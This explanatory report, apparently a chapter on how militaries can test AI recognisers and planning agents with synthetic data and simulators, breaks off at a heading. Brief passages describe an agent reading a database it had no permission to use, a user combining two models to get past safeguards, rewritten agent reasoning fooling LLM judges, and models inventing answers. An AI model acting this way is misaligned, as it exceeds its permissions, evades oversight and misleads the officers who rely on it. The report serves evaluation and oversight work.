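The easiest check on a dataset is to compare its summary statistics, such as average brightness or the share of each vehicle type, with those of real data. *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues, 2025) compared 51 search queries written by people with 31 written by language models. People's queries tended to be shorter, and "what" made up about 7% of their words, compared with 4% for the models. It also found that search systems tended to score higher on the models' queries, which suggests that these were easier, a difference that word counts alone wouldn't have shown.

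Matching statistics can also hide missing combinations of conditions, such as a hedge in the rain.

A more sensitive check is to train a classifier to tell real examples from generated ones. If it can't, it will be right about half the time on new examples. That is reassuring only if the classifier is able to detect important differences. Accuracy near 100% shows a consistent difference, but the difference may be harmless, such as slightly smoother noise in the generated pictures.

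In *When Does Training on synthetic data provably work?*, Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026) tested how differences between real and synthetic data affect training. They had one model describe each of 10,400 real photographs of big cats and bears, then gave the descriptions to four modern image generators, which produced 32,200 pictures with nearly the same subjects. Many looked like photographs to people, but a neural network distinguished them from the real photographs almost perfectly.

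Odunlami and colleagues then built a classifier to show how misleading a test on generated pictures could be. They trained it on generated pictures with correct labels and real ones with reversed labels. It was wrong on as few as 0.5% of the generated pictures but on 99.25% of the real ones. A buyer who tested it only on generated pictures would have thought it excellent. This was possible because the classifier could distinguish generated pictures from real ones.

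This also explains why a small measured distance between two datasets doesn't guarantee that a network that works on generated pictures will work on real ones. One common measure, the Wasserstein distance, is the smallest average change needed to turn the generated examples into the real ones. If every generated picture has a faint but consistent trace, this distance can be tiny, yet a flexible enough network can use the trace to treat the two kinds differently. The researchers proved that a guarantee is possible if the network's output and the correct answer both change only gradually between similar pictures, and if the real pictures are close enough to correctly classified generated ones.

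Ordinary training gave much better results than the worst case. Odunlami and colleagues trained 90 networks of different designs only on generated pictures. Networks that made fewer errors on new generated pictures also tended to make fewer on real ones. For the best of the four generators, error rates on generated pictures accounted for 92% of the variation in error rates on real ones.

This correlation helps in choosing between networks, but it doesn't show how well any of them will perform. If three networks had error rates of 2%, 4% and 6% on generated images and 20%, 25% and 30% on real ones, the correlation would be perfect. An army could use generated images to narrow 20 candidate recognisers down to three, and save its real images for testing those. It should be more careful if a developer has tuned a recogniser to the same generator, since the 90 networks were not tuned this way.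 Vehicles under netting may also be harder to generate faithfully than bears.

### Testing whether a dataset helps

A more direct check is to train a network on the generated or simulated data and test it on real data. Camus and colleagues found only through this check that training on rough 3D models had failed, because the training runs had looked normal.

Developers often want to know only whether adding a particular synthetic dataset to their real training data would help. Tao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Should I Use This Synthetic Dataset for Training?*, describe a way to find out with few real test examples. The developer trains one model on the real data alone and another on the real and synthetic data together, then runs both on the same real test examples and records how much the added data reduced the error on each.

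The test then calculates how likely the result would be by chance. If the added data make no difference, each change in error is equally likely to be an improvement or a deterioration of the same size. Suppose the second model does better on all five test vehicles. There are 32 possible combinations of improvement and deterioration across the five vehicles, and only one is all improvements, so chance would produce this result about 3% of the time.

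With more examples, the program tries random sets of signs instead of every possible set. Like the betting-based audit described earlier, it bets imaginary money, here that the actual average improvement will beat the average with random signs. If the money grows tenfold, the developer accepts the dataset, with at most a 10% risk of accepting a useless one. If a batch of examples looks unpromising, the developer collects a larger batch and carries the money over.

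One experiment used 196 synthetic datasets to train models that predict radio signal strength across an area. By one measure of error, 123 of the datasets helped. The method identified 57 of these after 50 test maps, while an older sequential test that compares average errors found four after 400. Conventional tests with a fixed number of examples sometimes did better, but the developer has to choose that number in advance.

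When the researchers measured how well the models predicted the area with a usable signal, only 93 of the same 196 datasets helped. Even a small change in the task can therefore determine whether a dataset is useful. The older test did slightly better than the new one on this second measure.

The method assumes that the added data can't make the model worse on average, but a cautious military buyer may want to test that assumption. In the radio experiment, the method's rate of wrong approvals rose to 9.6% with prolonged testing, just under the 10% limit. All three of the paper's experiments used computer-generated data even for the "real" examples, so the method still needs a trial on field measurements. The army would also need a separate test on vehicles under netting, since an average improvement could hide worse performance on them.

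### Provenance records and label audits

Provenance records show where data came from. Instruction 5000.61 requires a record of each simulation's version, its intended use, and the sources and dates of the associated data. As with machine labels, a developer can use these records to find and withdraw everything a faulty version produced. A buyer can use them to check that nobody validated the simulator with the data used to build it. The records can't show that the data are correct, because a label can be wrong even if its origin is fully documented.

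People can find wrong labels by auditing a random sample. If they check 300 labels and find no mistakes, the zero-failure rule puts the overall error rate at no more than about 1%, with 95% confidence. But in the earlier archive of 101,000 pictures, only about 1,000 show the air-defence vehicle, so a sample of 300 will include about three of them. Even if all three are labelled correctly, the error rate for that vehicle could be as high as 63% at the same confidence level. If the labelling model got half of the air-defence vehicles wrong, the audit would still have a 22% chance of finding no mistakes.

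Auditors can improve on this by sampling each label separately. Checking 300 pictures labelled "air-defence" would show whether those labels are reliable, but it wouldn't find the vehicles the model had missed, which are among the 100,000 or so pictures labelled "other". If the model had missed 200 vehicles under netting, as in the earlier example, auditors would have to check about 1,500 random pictures labelled "other" to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

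A targeted search can be much quicker. Suppose a second model labels 2,000 of the "other" pictures differently, and 100 of these contain missed vehicles. Checking 59 of these 2,000 pictures at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake. The auditors would still need a random sample of the whole archive to estimate the overall error rate, because the disputed labels are more doubtful than the rest.

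The auditors make mistakes too. If they catch only half of the wrong labels, 300 checks that find no errors support an error rate of at most 2% instead of 1%. To avoid automation bias, they should label the pictures without seeing the machine's answer, or use a ground team's log of vehicle positions where one exists.

### When labels and models share mistakes

Wrong labels in a test set can make a recogniser look worse or better than it is. Suppose each picture shows either an air-defence vehicle or another vehicle, and the recogniser is right on 85% of the pictures while the machine-generated labels are right on 90%. If their mistakes are independent, the recogniser will agree with the labels, and so appear to be right, on 78% of the pictures. Both are right on 76.5%, and both are wrong on 1.5%, where they still agree because there are only two possible answers.

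Now suppose the recogniser also makes every mistake that the labels contain. They then disagree only on the 5% of pictures where the recogniser alone is wrong, so the recogniser appears to be 95% accurate. In general, with two possible answers,

apparent accuracy = 1 − *m* − *e* + 2*b*,

where *m* is the recogniser's error rate, *e* is the share of wrong labels, and *b* is the share of pictures that both get wrong.

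| Pictures both get wrong | Apparent accuracy | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75% | 85% |
| 1.5% (independent mistakes) | 78% | 85% |
| 5% | 85% | 85% |
| 10% (every label mistake shared) | 95% | 85% |

Shared mistakes can also reverse a ranking. A perfect recogniser would score only 90% against these labels, because it would disagree with every wrong one, and so would rank below the flawed recogniser that scores 95%. The buyer can't find *b* from the labels and the recogniser's answers alone. Someone has to establish the correct answer for at least a sample of the pictures.

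There is little direct evidence on how often a labelling model and the system it judges share mistakes. Rahmani and colleagues examined 82 search queries for which both people and the language model GPT-4 had judged how relevant the results were. They estimated that using GPT-4's judgements raised search systems' scores by about 0.2 on a common scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4 tended to call a result somewhat relevant when people called it irrelevant.

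GPT-4's judgements also gave systems based on GPT models an extra advantage of 0.03 on the second measure, but no clear advantage on the first. Systems that combined GPT with another model, T5, did slightly worse than expected on the second measure. This suggests a small bias towards similar systems, but the evidence comes from one collection and one judging model. Rankings based on GPT-4's judgements agreed moderately to strongly with those based on human judgements. Like the generated pictures of cats and bears, the labels were therefore more useful for comparing systems than for measuring how good each one was.

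### Whether one computer can check another

A second model can help check a model's labels, but how much it helps depends on whether the two models make the same mistakes. Suppose two models sort pictures into two classes, each mislabels 10% of them, and the developer keeps only the labels on which they agree. If their mistakes are independent, they agree on 82% of the pictures, and only 1.2% of those labels are wrong. If they share most of their mistakes, so that both are wrong on 8% of the pictures, they agree on 96%, and 8.3% of those labels are wrong.

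Two models that learned from the same data may agree more often than two that learned from different data, but their agreement is much weaker evidence of quality. If a contractor cites 96% agreement between two models as proof of quality, that figure may only reflect their shared training data.

Using different programmers or network designs doesn't guarantee independent errors, as the shared failures in Knight and Leveson's experiment suggest. Some inputs are hard for everyone, such as a launcher under netting at dusk, which may fool two otherwise unrelated recognisers and a human analyst.

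Comparing simulators has the same weakness. DoD's manual lists comparison with a more detailed model as one alternative when live data are missing. If two radar simulators calculate the echoes differently, disagreement between them can reveal a fault in one. But if both use a 3D bulldozer model that is 25 cm too wide, the comparison will not reveal that error.

A check is more likely to be independent if it uses a different kind of evidence. For example, a program can calculate the height of the sun from the date, time and place. With the sun 30 degrees above the horizon, a vehicle 3 metres tall casts a shadow about 5.2 metres long on flat ground. If a generated picture of that scene shows a 2-metre shadow, it contains an error, even if it passes a check by another image model. The calculation doesn't depend on the image model's training data, but it can't be used to check whether a launch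 tube on the vehicle is in the right place. Radar images or position logs can similarly help check the labels on camera pictures.

Some machine-generated text can be used to test a language model with questions whose correct answers were set before the text was produced. Roig, who works for the AI company Kamiwaza, first fills a database with invented but consistent facts, then uses fixed templates to turn them into documents. No language model writes the documents or scores the answers. An army could use the same method to produce invented reports of unit movements, ask a language model how many launchers a unit had on a given day, and check its answer against the database.

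Roig presents success on template-generated documents as necessary but not sufficient for good performance on real ones. Real reports contain contradictions, misspelled names and deliberate deception, which templates would have to imitate. The method can expose a model that miscounts launchers even in tidy reports, but not one that is misled by a false report planted by the enemy.

An army can therefore have computers check every item and save its scarce ground truth for the most informative cases. These include pictures on which the models disagree, since at least one model must be wrong. The army should also check some pictures on which they all agree, because an audit limited to disagreements will miss mistakes that all the models make.

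## Using machine-generated data for testing and calibration

Suppose the army wants to know how often the drone's search missions succeed. A mission succeeds if the operator gets a correct alert about an air-defence vehicle in time. Live missions need aircraft, crews and a vehicle to find, so testers run 10,000 missions in a simulator, and 88% succeed. With that many runs, the margin of error is only about 0.6 percentage points.

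That margin doesn't include the simulator's systematic error, which more runs can't reduce. If the real drone would succeed in 80% of missions, the test's estimate is precise but 8 points too high. Testers can correct this with a small number of live missions if they also simulate those missions and compare the results.

### Correcting the simulator's answer

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) describes a general way to combine many easily obtained predictions with a few trusted measurements. It builds on a method that survey statisticians already used. For the drone, the predictions come from simulation and the trusted measurements come from live missions.

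Suppose testers fly 100 live missions and simulate each one under the same conditions. The simulator predicts that 90% will succeed, but only 82% do, so its predictions are 8 points too high on average. If a larger set of simulated missions has an 88% success rate, subtracting 8 points gives a corrected estimate of 80%.

Written as a formula, with *N* missions that testers only simulate and *n* that they also fly,

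corrected estimate = (1/*N*) Σ *f_j* + (1/*n*) Σ (*y_i* − *f_i*),

where *f* is the predicted result of a mission and *y* is the real one (1 for success, 0 for failure).

The estimate is 80%, even though 82% of the live missions succeeded. The simulator predicted 90% success for the live missions but 88% for the larger set, which suggests that the live missions happened to be slightly easier than usual. The correction adjusts for this difference.

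A poor simulator makes the method's estimate noisier but doesn't bias it, provided the live and simulated missions come from the same mix of conditions. The average prediction is then the same for both groups in the long run, so the predictions cancel out and leave the real success rate.

### What simulated missions add to live ones

The noise in the corrected estimate depends mainly on whether the simulator predicts failure for the missions that actually fail. In the example, it predicted 10 failures and the drone failed 18 times. If all 10 predicted failures were among the 18, the corrected estimate has a margin of error of about 5.4 points, compared with 7.5 for the live missions alone. If only five of the 10 were, the margin grows to 8.2 points, and the army would have had a more precise estimate from the live missions alone.

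Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, addressed this problem by giving the predictions a weight, *w*. The estimate for the drone becomes

82% + *w* × (88% − 90%).

A weight of 0 ignores the simulator, and a weight of 1 gives the full correction and the answer of 80%. To find the best weight, let *σ_y* and *σ_f* be the standard deviations of the real and predicted results, and let *r* be the correlation between them across missions. With many simulated runs, almost all the noise comes from the live missions, and each contributes a variance of

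*σ_y*² − 2*wrσ_yσ_f* + *w*²*σ_f*².

The variance is smallest when *w* = *rσ_y*/*σ_f*, where it equals *σ_y*²(1 − *r*²). The live missions alone would give a variance of *σ_y*², so adding the simulator multiplies the variance by 1 − *r*². If all 10 predicted failures happened, *r* is 0.71, the best weight is 0.91 and the estimate is 80.2%. If only five happened, *r* is 0.28, the best weight is 0.36 and the estimate is 81.3%.

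| Correlation between predicted and real results | Variance left | 100 live missions count as |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99% | 101 |
| 0.3 | 91% | 110 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 133 |
| 0.7 | 51% | 196 |
| 0.9 | 19% | 526 |

These figures assume an unlimited number of simulated missions. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a study from the chipmaker NVIDIA, gives the formula for a limited number, *k*, which replaces *r*² with *r*² × *k*/(*k* + *n*), where *n* is the number of live missions. With a correlation of 0.7 and 100 live missions, adding 100 simulated missions makes the live missions count as about 132, adding 1,000 makes them count as 180, and adding 10,000 makes them count as 194. After the first thousand or so, the army would gain more by improving the predictions than by running more simulated missions.

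Training a small model to estimate the real result from the simulator's output and features of the mission, such as the light and the background, can improve the predictions. Luo and colleagues raised the correlation this way on a self-driving dataset. But paired missions used for training can't also go into the estimate. Suppose the army uses 30 of its 100 pairs for training. If the correlation rises from 0.3 to 0.7, the remaining 70 missions count as 137, compared with 110 before. If it rises only to 0.5, they count as 93, which is fewer than before.

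The same correction works for machine labels on real pictures. In the earlier example of shared mistakes, a recogniser appeared to be 95% accurate against machine labels when its true accuracy was 85%. If experts labelled a random 100 of the pictures, the average difference between the recogniser's scores against the machine and expert labels would reveal the 10-point error. Using the machine labels with those 100 expert labels would give an estimate about as precise as one from 142 expert labels alone.

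### Conditions for a valid correction

Testers must choose the live missions at random from the conditions in which the army intends to use the drone. They can list all the missions first and then draw 100 of them to fly. In practice, weather will prevent some of these flights, and a test range may be available only in July. If every live mission takes place in July, the 8-point correction measures the simulator's error in summer, and testers would be guessing if they applied it to simulated winter missions.

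The predictions must also be independent of the live results, for the same reason that engineers can't validate a simulator with the data they used to build it. Testers should therefore freeze the simulator before the first live flight. The missions have to be separate trials too.

Choosing the weight is also difficult because testers have to estimate the correlation from the same few live missions. *PPI++* reported intervals that always improve on those from real data alone, but the proof applies only as the number of real measurements becomes large. In *No Free Lunch*, Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) analyzed small samples. They found that for measurements that follow a bell curve, such as the error in a vehicle's reported position, the correlation must exceed 1/√(*n* − 2) for the simulator to help at all, where *n* is the number of live missions. That threshold is about 0.10 for 100 missions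 and 0.24 for 20.

Using the same missions to choose the weight and calculate the estimate also tends to make the margin of error look too small. Testers can avoid this by splitting the missions in half and using each half to set the weight for the other. The correlation then has to be higher, at least 0.14 for 100 missions and 0.35 for 20. Mani and colleagues conclude that the method is useful but that its users implicitly assume their predictions are good enough. An army could test this assumption with developmental trials of the same version before deciding how many live missions to buy.

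The correction helps least when failures are rare. If all 29 live trials succeed, the real results don't vary, so they can't show whether the simulator predicts failures correctly. The estimated weight is then zero, and the army has to use the zero-failure rule again. Luo and colleagues also point out that their method estimates averages, and that full validation must also measure extreme cases and target known kinds of failure.

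### Results from robotics

The best direct evidence on the value of simulated trials comes from tests of robot arms. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) tested how well a robot could pick up and put down about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They made a 3D model of each object from a single photograph and repeated the trials in a simulator.

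For one control program, the correlation between simulated and real scores was 0.72. With 60 paired objects and 700 extra simulated ones, the range of uncertainty narrowed from 18.7 points to 16, which saved more than a quarter of the real trials. The formula above suggests that the best possible weighting would have saved nearly half. The actual saving was probably smaller because the researchers used the full correction without a weight and calculated cautious margins that hold for any number of trials.

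A second program gave a more worrying result. When the objects started in any of four positions, the correlation was 0.59 and the method saved over 20% of the real trials. When the researchers left out the hardest position, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the method saved no trials. The simulator had correctly predicted that one position was harder than the others, but not which objects the robot would drop in the easier ones. Similarly, a drone simulator might correctly predict that vehicles are harder to find at woodland edges, and so have a good overall correlation, but be no help in measuring performance at those edges alone.

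The experiment also shows that the method's conditions are hard to meet. The extra simulated objects came from online collections, not the source of the 120 real ones. Badithela and colleagues removed types of object with no real counterpart, but the two groups still matched only approximately. They also found that repeating a real trial from the same starting position could give a different result, which limits how well any simulator can predict real results.

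Studies in this field sometimes report much higher correlations, but these usually measure something else. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 between predicted and real success rates. A model generated video of what a robot would do, and GPT-5 judged from the video whether the robot succeeded. The correlation was calculated from the average results of six robot control programs, each over 90 sessions. This is good evidence that the model can rank programs. But an acceptance test concerns one system, and the correction depends on predicting which of that system's missions will fail. A simulator could get all six averages right and still be unable to predict those failures.

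### Calibrating with generated examples

Calibration sets also run short of real examples. Conformal prediction, which gives a set of possible answers, needs at least 19 real examples for a useful 95% guarantee. With only 15 air-defence vehicles in the calibration set, the method can meet that guarantee only by listing every possible answer for every vehicle.

*Synthetic-Powered Predictive Inference* (Bashari, Lotan and colleagues, 2025) tested a way round this on everyday photographs, using 15 real images and 1,000 from an image generator. Treating the generated images as real gave smaller sets of possible answers, but for some types of object the sets contained the right answer less than 95% of the time. The paper's method takes the cut-off from the generated images and uses the real ones to limit how far wrong it can be.

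To set the limits, the method calculates where each real score would probably rank among the generated scores if both came from the same source. This gives a lower and an upper limit for the cut-off, both taken from the ranked real scores. With 15 real images, 1,000 generated ones and the researchers' settings, the cut-off is the one calculated from the generated scores or the highest real score, whichever is higher.

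This guarantees a minimum coverage even if the generated images are very poor. A new vehicle's score exceeds all 15 real ones only one time in 16, by the same counting argument as in ordinary conformal prediction. The set therefore contains the right answer at least 15 times in 16, or about 94% of the time, instead of the intended 95%. If the generated images are much harder than real ones, the cut-off will be too high, and the sets will contain the right answer often enough but may list too many answers to be useful.

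A more general version, described in *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (Simeone and Romano, 2025), lets the user choose how much coverage to risk. Suppose the army wants 95% coverage and will tolerate 90%. The program calculates a 95% set of answers from the real and generated examples together, a 90% set from the real examples alone, and a 95% set from the real examples alone. It keeps every answer that is in either of the first two sets and also in the third. Bad generated data can't push coverage below 90%, and the result is never larger than the 95% set from real examples alone.

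As in ordinary conformal prediction, these guarantees are averages over possible sets of vehicles, so coverage with any one set of 15 can be much lower. If the cut-off is the highest real score, there is a one in 20 chance that true coverage is below about 82%. The guarantees hold even if the generator is bad, but they can fail if the vehicles' camouflage changes.

### A generated test set in medicine

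Hospitals have a similar shortage of test images for some groups of patients. In *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (July 2026), Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues examined whether generated chest scans could fill the gap. They adapted the image generator Stable Diffusion to produce scans for a given age group, sex and diagnosis, then used the scans to test programs that detect COVID-19.

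The program ranked the generated scans almost as well as real ones. In random pairs of one infected and one healthy scan, the infected scan scored higher 99.96% of the time with real scans and 99.85% with generated ones. But results that depended on the alert threshold differed more. The table shows how far testing on generated scans underestimated the program's F1 score, which combines precision and recall.

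| Where the threshold came from | Threshold | Underestimate of F1 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Default setting | 0.50 | 2.5 |
| Tuned on real validation scans | 0.24 | 1.3 |
| Tuned on the generated test scans | 0.09 | 0.8 |

Tuning the threshold on the generated scans hides part of the difference that the comparison is meant to measure, so the smallest gap is the least trustworthy. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend choosing the threshold on real data and keeping it fixed. The drone should therefore be tested at the threshold the army will use in service, even if another threshold makes the simulator look more accurate.

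The generated scans were most useful for small groups of patients. The researchers checked performance estimates from the generated scans and from a small real test set against a much larger real test set. For groups with fewer than 1,500 scans in the small real set, the average error was 0.08 with the generated scans and 0.18 with the real ones, on a performance measure with a maximum of 1. For larger groups, the small real set was more accurate, with an average error of 0.07 compared with 0.18 for the generated scans. The generated scans also gave the correct ranking of seven patient groups by performance.

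This result is weaker support for military use than it seems. The generator had learned from about 63,000 real scans of 644 patients, while the small real test set covered only 187 patients. Anyone with scans of 644 patients could test on them directly. The researchers also included the generator's training scans in the real test sets, so the large set they used as the standard wasn't independent of the generator. The crossover came at 1,500 scans, which is only around 17 patients at about 90 scans each. An army with pictures of 40 vehicles has far less data to train a generator on, and can't assume that the crossover would come at the same point.

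### Correcting the confidence of AI judges

Language models also grade other models' work. An army might use one to check thousands of draft strike plans and estimate the probability that each is sound. Before relying on these probabilities, developers usually correct them using examples with known answers. Reusing a correction from another task would be convenient.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, tested this in 1,176 transfers between tasks such as mathematics, coding and summarising text. They compared two corrections. Temperature scaling adjusts the scores with one number, and Platt scaling adds a second number that shifts them all up or down. The table shows how often each correction made the judge's Brier score worse in the main group of 448 transfers.

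| Correction | Fitted on a different task | Fitted on 16 examples from the new task |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 13% | 9% |
| Platt scaling | 34% | 12% |

Part of the paper's headline difference between 9% and 34% comes from comparing two kinds of correction. For temperature scaling alone, the 16 local examples brought a modest improvement. A change of task probably harms Platt scaling more, because its second parameter reflects how often answers were right in the old task. With four larger judges, a Platt correction from another task made the score worse in 55% of cases.

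The researchers found it hard to predict which corrections would fail. A large difference in accuracy between the two tasks predicted failure only weakly, and hardly at all when a different model wrote the answers. A formal test for bad corrections caught only 13% of them, even with 1,024 labelled examples. Using just 16 of those labels to fit a new correction did more good.

Better probabilities didn't guarantee better decisions, however. When the researchers accepted every answer with a score of at least 0.5, Platt scaling fitted on other tasks raised the average decision loss from 0.51 to 0.73. This happened because it pushed many scores below the threshold, as temperature scaling did with some of the drone's alerts. Each transfer had only 24 test items, so the averages are more reliable than any single result, and none of the tasks resembled military planning. Having experienced officers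 check sixteen plans would still be a useful precaution that takes little effort.

### Applying these methods to military tests

Defence researchers have called for this kind of combined evidence but have published less on how well it works. In *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024), Seif, Sonanis and colleagues, one of whom worked in the Pentagon's operational test office, argue that testers should treat simulations, contractor tests and field trials as one body of evidence. As an example, they examine software that finds and tracks people and vehicles in drone video, using sharp and blurred footage, cheap and better cameras, and scenes from video games and real combat. They don't combine the results into a single estimate, and conclude that existing methods for doing so still need adapting to AI.

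Seif and colleagues also suggest sharing summaries of developers' test data, because the full data are often proprietary. Summaries would help testers find weak spots, but they aren't enough for a weighted correction. To calculate the correlation, the army needs the predicted and real results of every paired mission. The contract should therefore give the army these records and access to the simulator, so government testers can run the paired missions themselves.

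Prediction-powered inference fits the American rule that simulation alone can't count as an operational test, because it always needs live trials. It doesn't remove the need for accreditation, and a single correction can still mislead. Suppose the simulator predicts 88% success everywhere, but is 4 points too high on open ground and 24 points too high at woodland edges. If 80% of missions are over open ground and the rest are at woodland edges, the average error is 8 points and the corrected estimate of 80% is right. If the enemy then moves every vehicle to woodland edges, the true rate falls to 64%, but the corrected estimate is still 80%. The army would need enough live missions at woodland edges to calculate a separate correction there.

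Missile defence may have too few live trials for the method to work. Testers might have five live intercepts and thousands of simulated ones from which to estimate how close an interceptor passes to the centre of its target. By Mani and colleagues' formula for normally distributed data, the simulations would improve the estimate only if the correlation between live and simulated results exceeded 0.58, and five pairs of results are too few to show whether it does.

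## Generative models, agents and systems that change after acceptance

The drone's recogniser does the same task for every vehicle, and a team on the ground can record the right answer. Suppose the army also wants software that plans strikes. An officer gives it a list of targets, and the software checks the weather and which aircraft are ready, works out the fuel and writes a plan. Two very different plans may both be good, and testers can't use a ground log to decide which is better. The Department of Defense manual for testing AI excludes generative models for now, so a buyer has less official guidance on how to accept such software.

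### Why agents are harder to accept

The planning software is an agent, meaning a language model with tools (here, databases and a fuel calculator), usually a memory, and a program that keeps calling the model until the task is done.

Officers can specify that a plan must leave enough fuel for the return flight, but they can't list every acceptable plan. Someone has to grade each plan the agent produces, and experienced graders may disagree. The agent can also reach a good plan through bad steps. It may have read a database it had no permission to use, or made two fuel errors that cancelled out. Testers therefore need to examine the whole sequence of steps, which researchers call the trajectory.

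The same request can also produce a different plan each time, because language models usually generate text partly at random. Running one task ten times shows how much the agent varies on that task, but the ten runs, like ten frames from one drone pass, give little information about other tasks.

### How small errors grow over a long task

Suppose each step has an error rate *e*, any uncorrected error spoils the plan, and errors are independent. The chance of completing *n* steps without an error is then

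(1 − *e*)ⁿ.

| Error rate per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 8% | under 0.1% |
| 1% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 95% | 82% |

An agent that is right 99% of the time at each step would get about four in ten 50-step plans wrong. To get 90% of them right, it would need an error rate of about 0.2% per step.

Real errors often aren't independent, so the share of sound plans can be higher or lower than in the table. Suppose 5% of tasks include a misleading report that causes errors in a fifth of the steps, and the agent makes no errors on the other tasks. The average error rate is still 1% per step, but about 95% of 50-step plans are sound because the errors are concentrated in a few tasks. If the agent instead gets worse as its notes grow longer, with a 1% error rate in the first 25 steps and 3% in the next 25, only 36% of plans are sound, and a test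 on short tasks would miss the problem. With a constant 1% error rate, an agent that notices and repairs half of its errors produces 78% sound plans instead of 61%.

Testers should therefore measure success on complete tasks of realistic length. The zero-failure rule then applies to tasks rather than steps, so the agent must complete 29 different tasks in a row to support a 90% success rate.

### The 2026 study of agents in command and control

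*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, August 2026) examines which established test methods still support conclusions about agents. Command and control is the work of directing forces, including planning and keeping track of the situation. The researchers extracted 240 testing practices from 26 public documents, mainly from the US, the UK and NATO, and interviewed about a dozen specialists. They found eight assumptions behind the practices and argued that agents weaken all of them.

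| What the tests assume | How an agent weakens the assumption |
|---|---|
| A few cases can represent each class of behaviour | Two transfers of units look alike, but one leaves the main attack unprotected |
| Testers can specify the inputs | The agent decides which sensors and reports to consult |
| The connected systems stay the same | New tools, databases or agents can join after certification |
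| Repeated runs are independent samples of a stable process | Early variation affects later steps, and memory can link one run to the next |
| Evidence stays valid until someone declares a change | Stored memory alters behaviour without a new software version |
| The objective is fixed | The agent reorders priorities as the situation develops |
| Tests of the parts are a guide to the whole | One agent's input is text that another agent has just written |
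| A person can supervise the system | Faster work leaves less time to notice a problem and step in |

The seventh assumption matters when several agents share a job. One might plan the strike, another the supplies and a third the surveillance. Each plan could be valid but follow a different timetable, and the fault would appear only when someone combined them. Security can fail in a similar way. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which two models each complied with a malicious user less than 3% of the time, but the user got unsafe results 43% of the time by combining the two models.

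The study concludes that public evidence doesn't support broad claims about how a whole agent system will behave, but that testers could support narrower claims if the methods mature. One such claim is that an agent is fit for a specific role in stated conditions, such as proposing refuelling plans from three named databases. Developers of self-driving cars already define operating conditions in this way, but battlefields are harder to describe than roads, partly because an enemy is trying to change the conditions.

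Another narrower claim is that testers can recognise an unsafe trajectory even when the final answer looks good. Language models can grade long records quickly, but according to the study they are better suited to exploration than to certification. In the first expert-annotated benchmark of language models used as judges in this way, none did well on every type of task. In another experiment, rewriting an agent's reasoning without changing its actions raised the judges' false-positive rate by up to 90%.

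Testers could also claim that a separate program blocks certain actions, such as sending an aircraft a message that an officer hasn't approved. This is probably the strongest kind of evidence available, because the rule holds even when the language model makes a mistake, provided every message passes through the program. But it is hard to write such a rule for a requirement like "follow the commander's intent."

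Finally, testers could measure the variation between runs and show that it stays within a stated range. Without that measurement, they can't tell whether an improvement is real or due to chance. According to research cited in the study, the reported effects of seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents were smaller than the variation between runs.

Richard and colleagues inferred these weaknesses from descriptions of tests and agents, without testing any agents. Classified programmes may already have solved some of the problems, and many of the proposed methods are untried in command and control. The study also leaves open how to show that people can supervise agents effectively. It explains well why an agent that passes its tests may still fail in the field, but it doesn't measure how often agents fail there.

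### Agent Network and its testing commitments

The US military is already buying such systems. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, whose agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders options within seconds. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office leads the project with the commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America. The companies involved include Palantir, whose software underpins Maven, and Lumbra, which makes software for coordinating AI systems.

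The department promises "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" throughout development and fielding. The announcement gives no methods, pass marks or rules for retesting, so outsiders can't yet judge what the promise requires.

The department also says that Agent Network doesn't select or strike targets by itself and that commanders make every decision. Its safety therefore depends heavily on human supervision. A commander who receives options in seconds may need much longer to check the reports behind them. An operational test could plant errors in some of the options, as in the reliance tests described earlier.

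Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) quotes a defence intelligence security official outside the programme, who described enthusiasm for letting people build their own agents. The official also said that tracking every agent's performance is a major challenge and governing them all will be nearly impossible. An acceptance test for one agent doesn't cover other agents that staff officers build later.

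### How often leading models guess

A planning agent that has no fuel figure for an aircraft should report this instead of inventing one. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge from the independent evaluation firm Artificial Analysis, measures the tendency of general-purpose models to invent answers. Of the questions that a model fails to answer correctly, the hallucination rate is the share that it answers wrongly instead of partially or not at all.

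Rates varied widely in autumn 2026. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59% at its maximum effort setting, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon had rates of about 4% at the settings that produced their lowest rates.

The model with the most correct answers can still guess often. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the test with 79% correct and a net score of 67, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It therefore answered about 12% of the questions wrong, more than half of the 21% it didn't get right.

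Which kind of model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. Suppose model A answers 75 of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on 15 of the rest, while model B answers 55 correctly and guesses wrongly on two. A gives more correct answers, but one in six of its answers is wrong, compared with about one in 28 for B. An officer who can't check the answers might prefer B.

These results come from general knowledge questions. An agent that looks up fuel figures relies less on what the model learned in training, but the same tendency could lead it to make up a figure that is missing from the database.

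A contract that limits an error rate also has to define how that rate is calculated. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that OpenAI changed its published hallucination rate for GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model, from 4.2% to 2% within hours. Artificial Analysis had reported a rate of 51% for the same model that month, using a measure that excludes every question the model answers correctly.

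### Leaked questions and model-written tests

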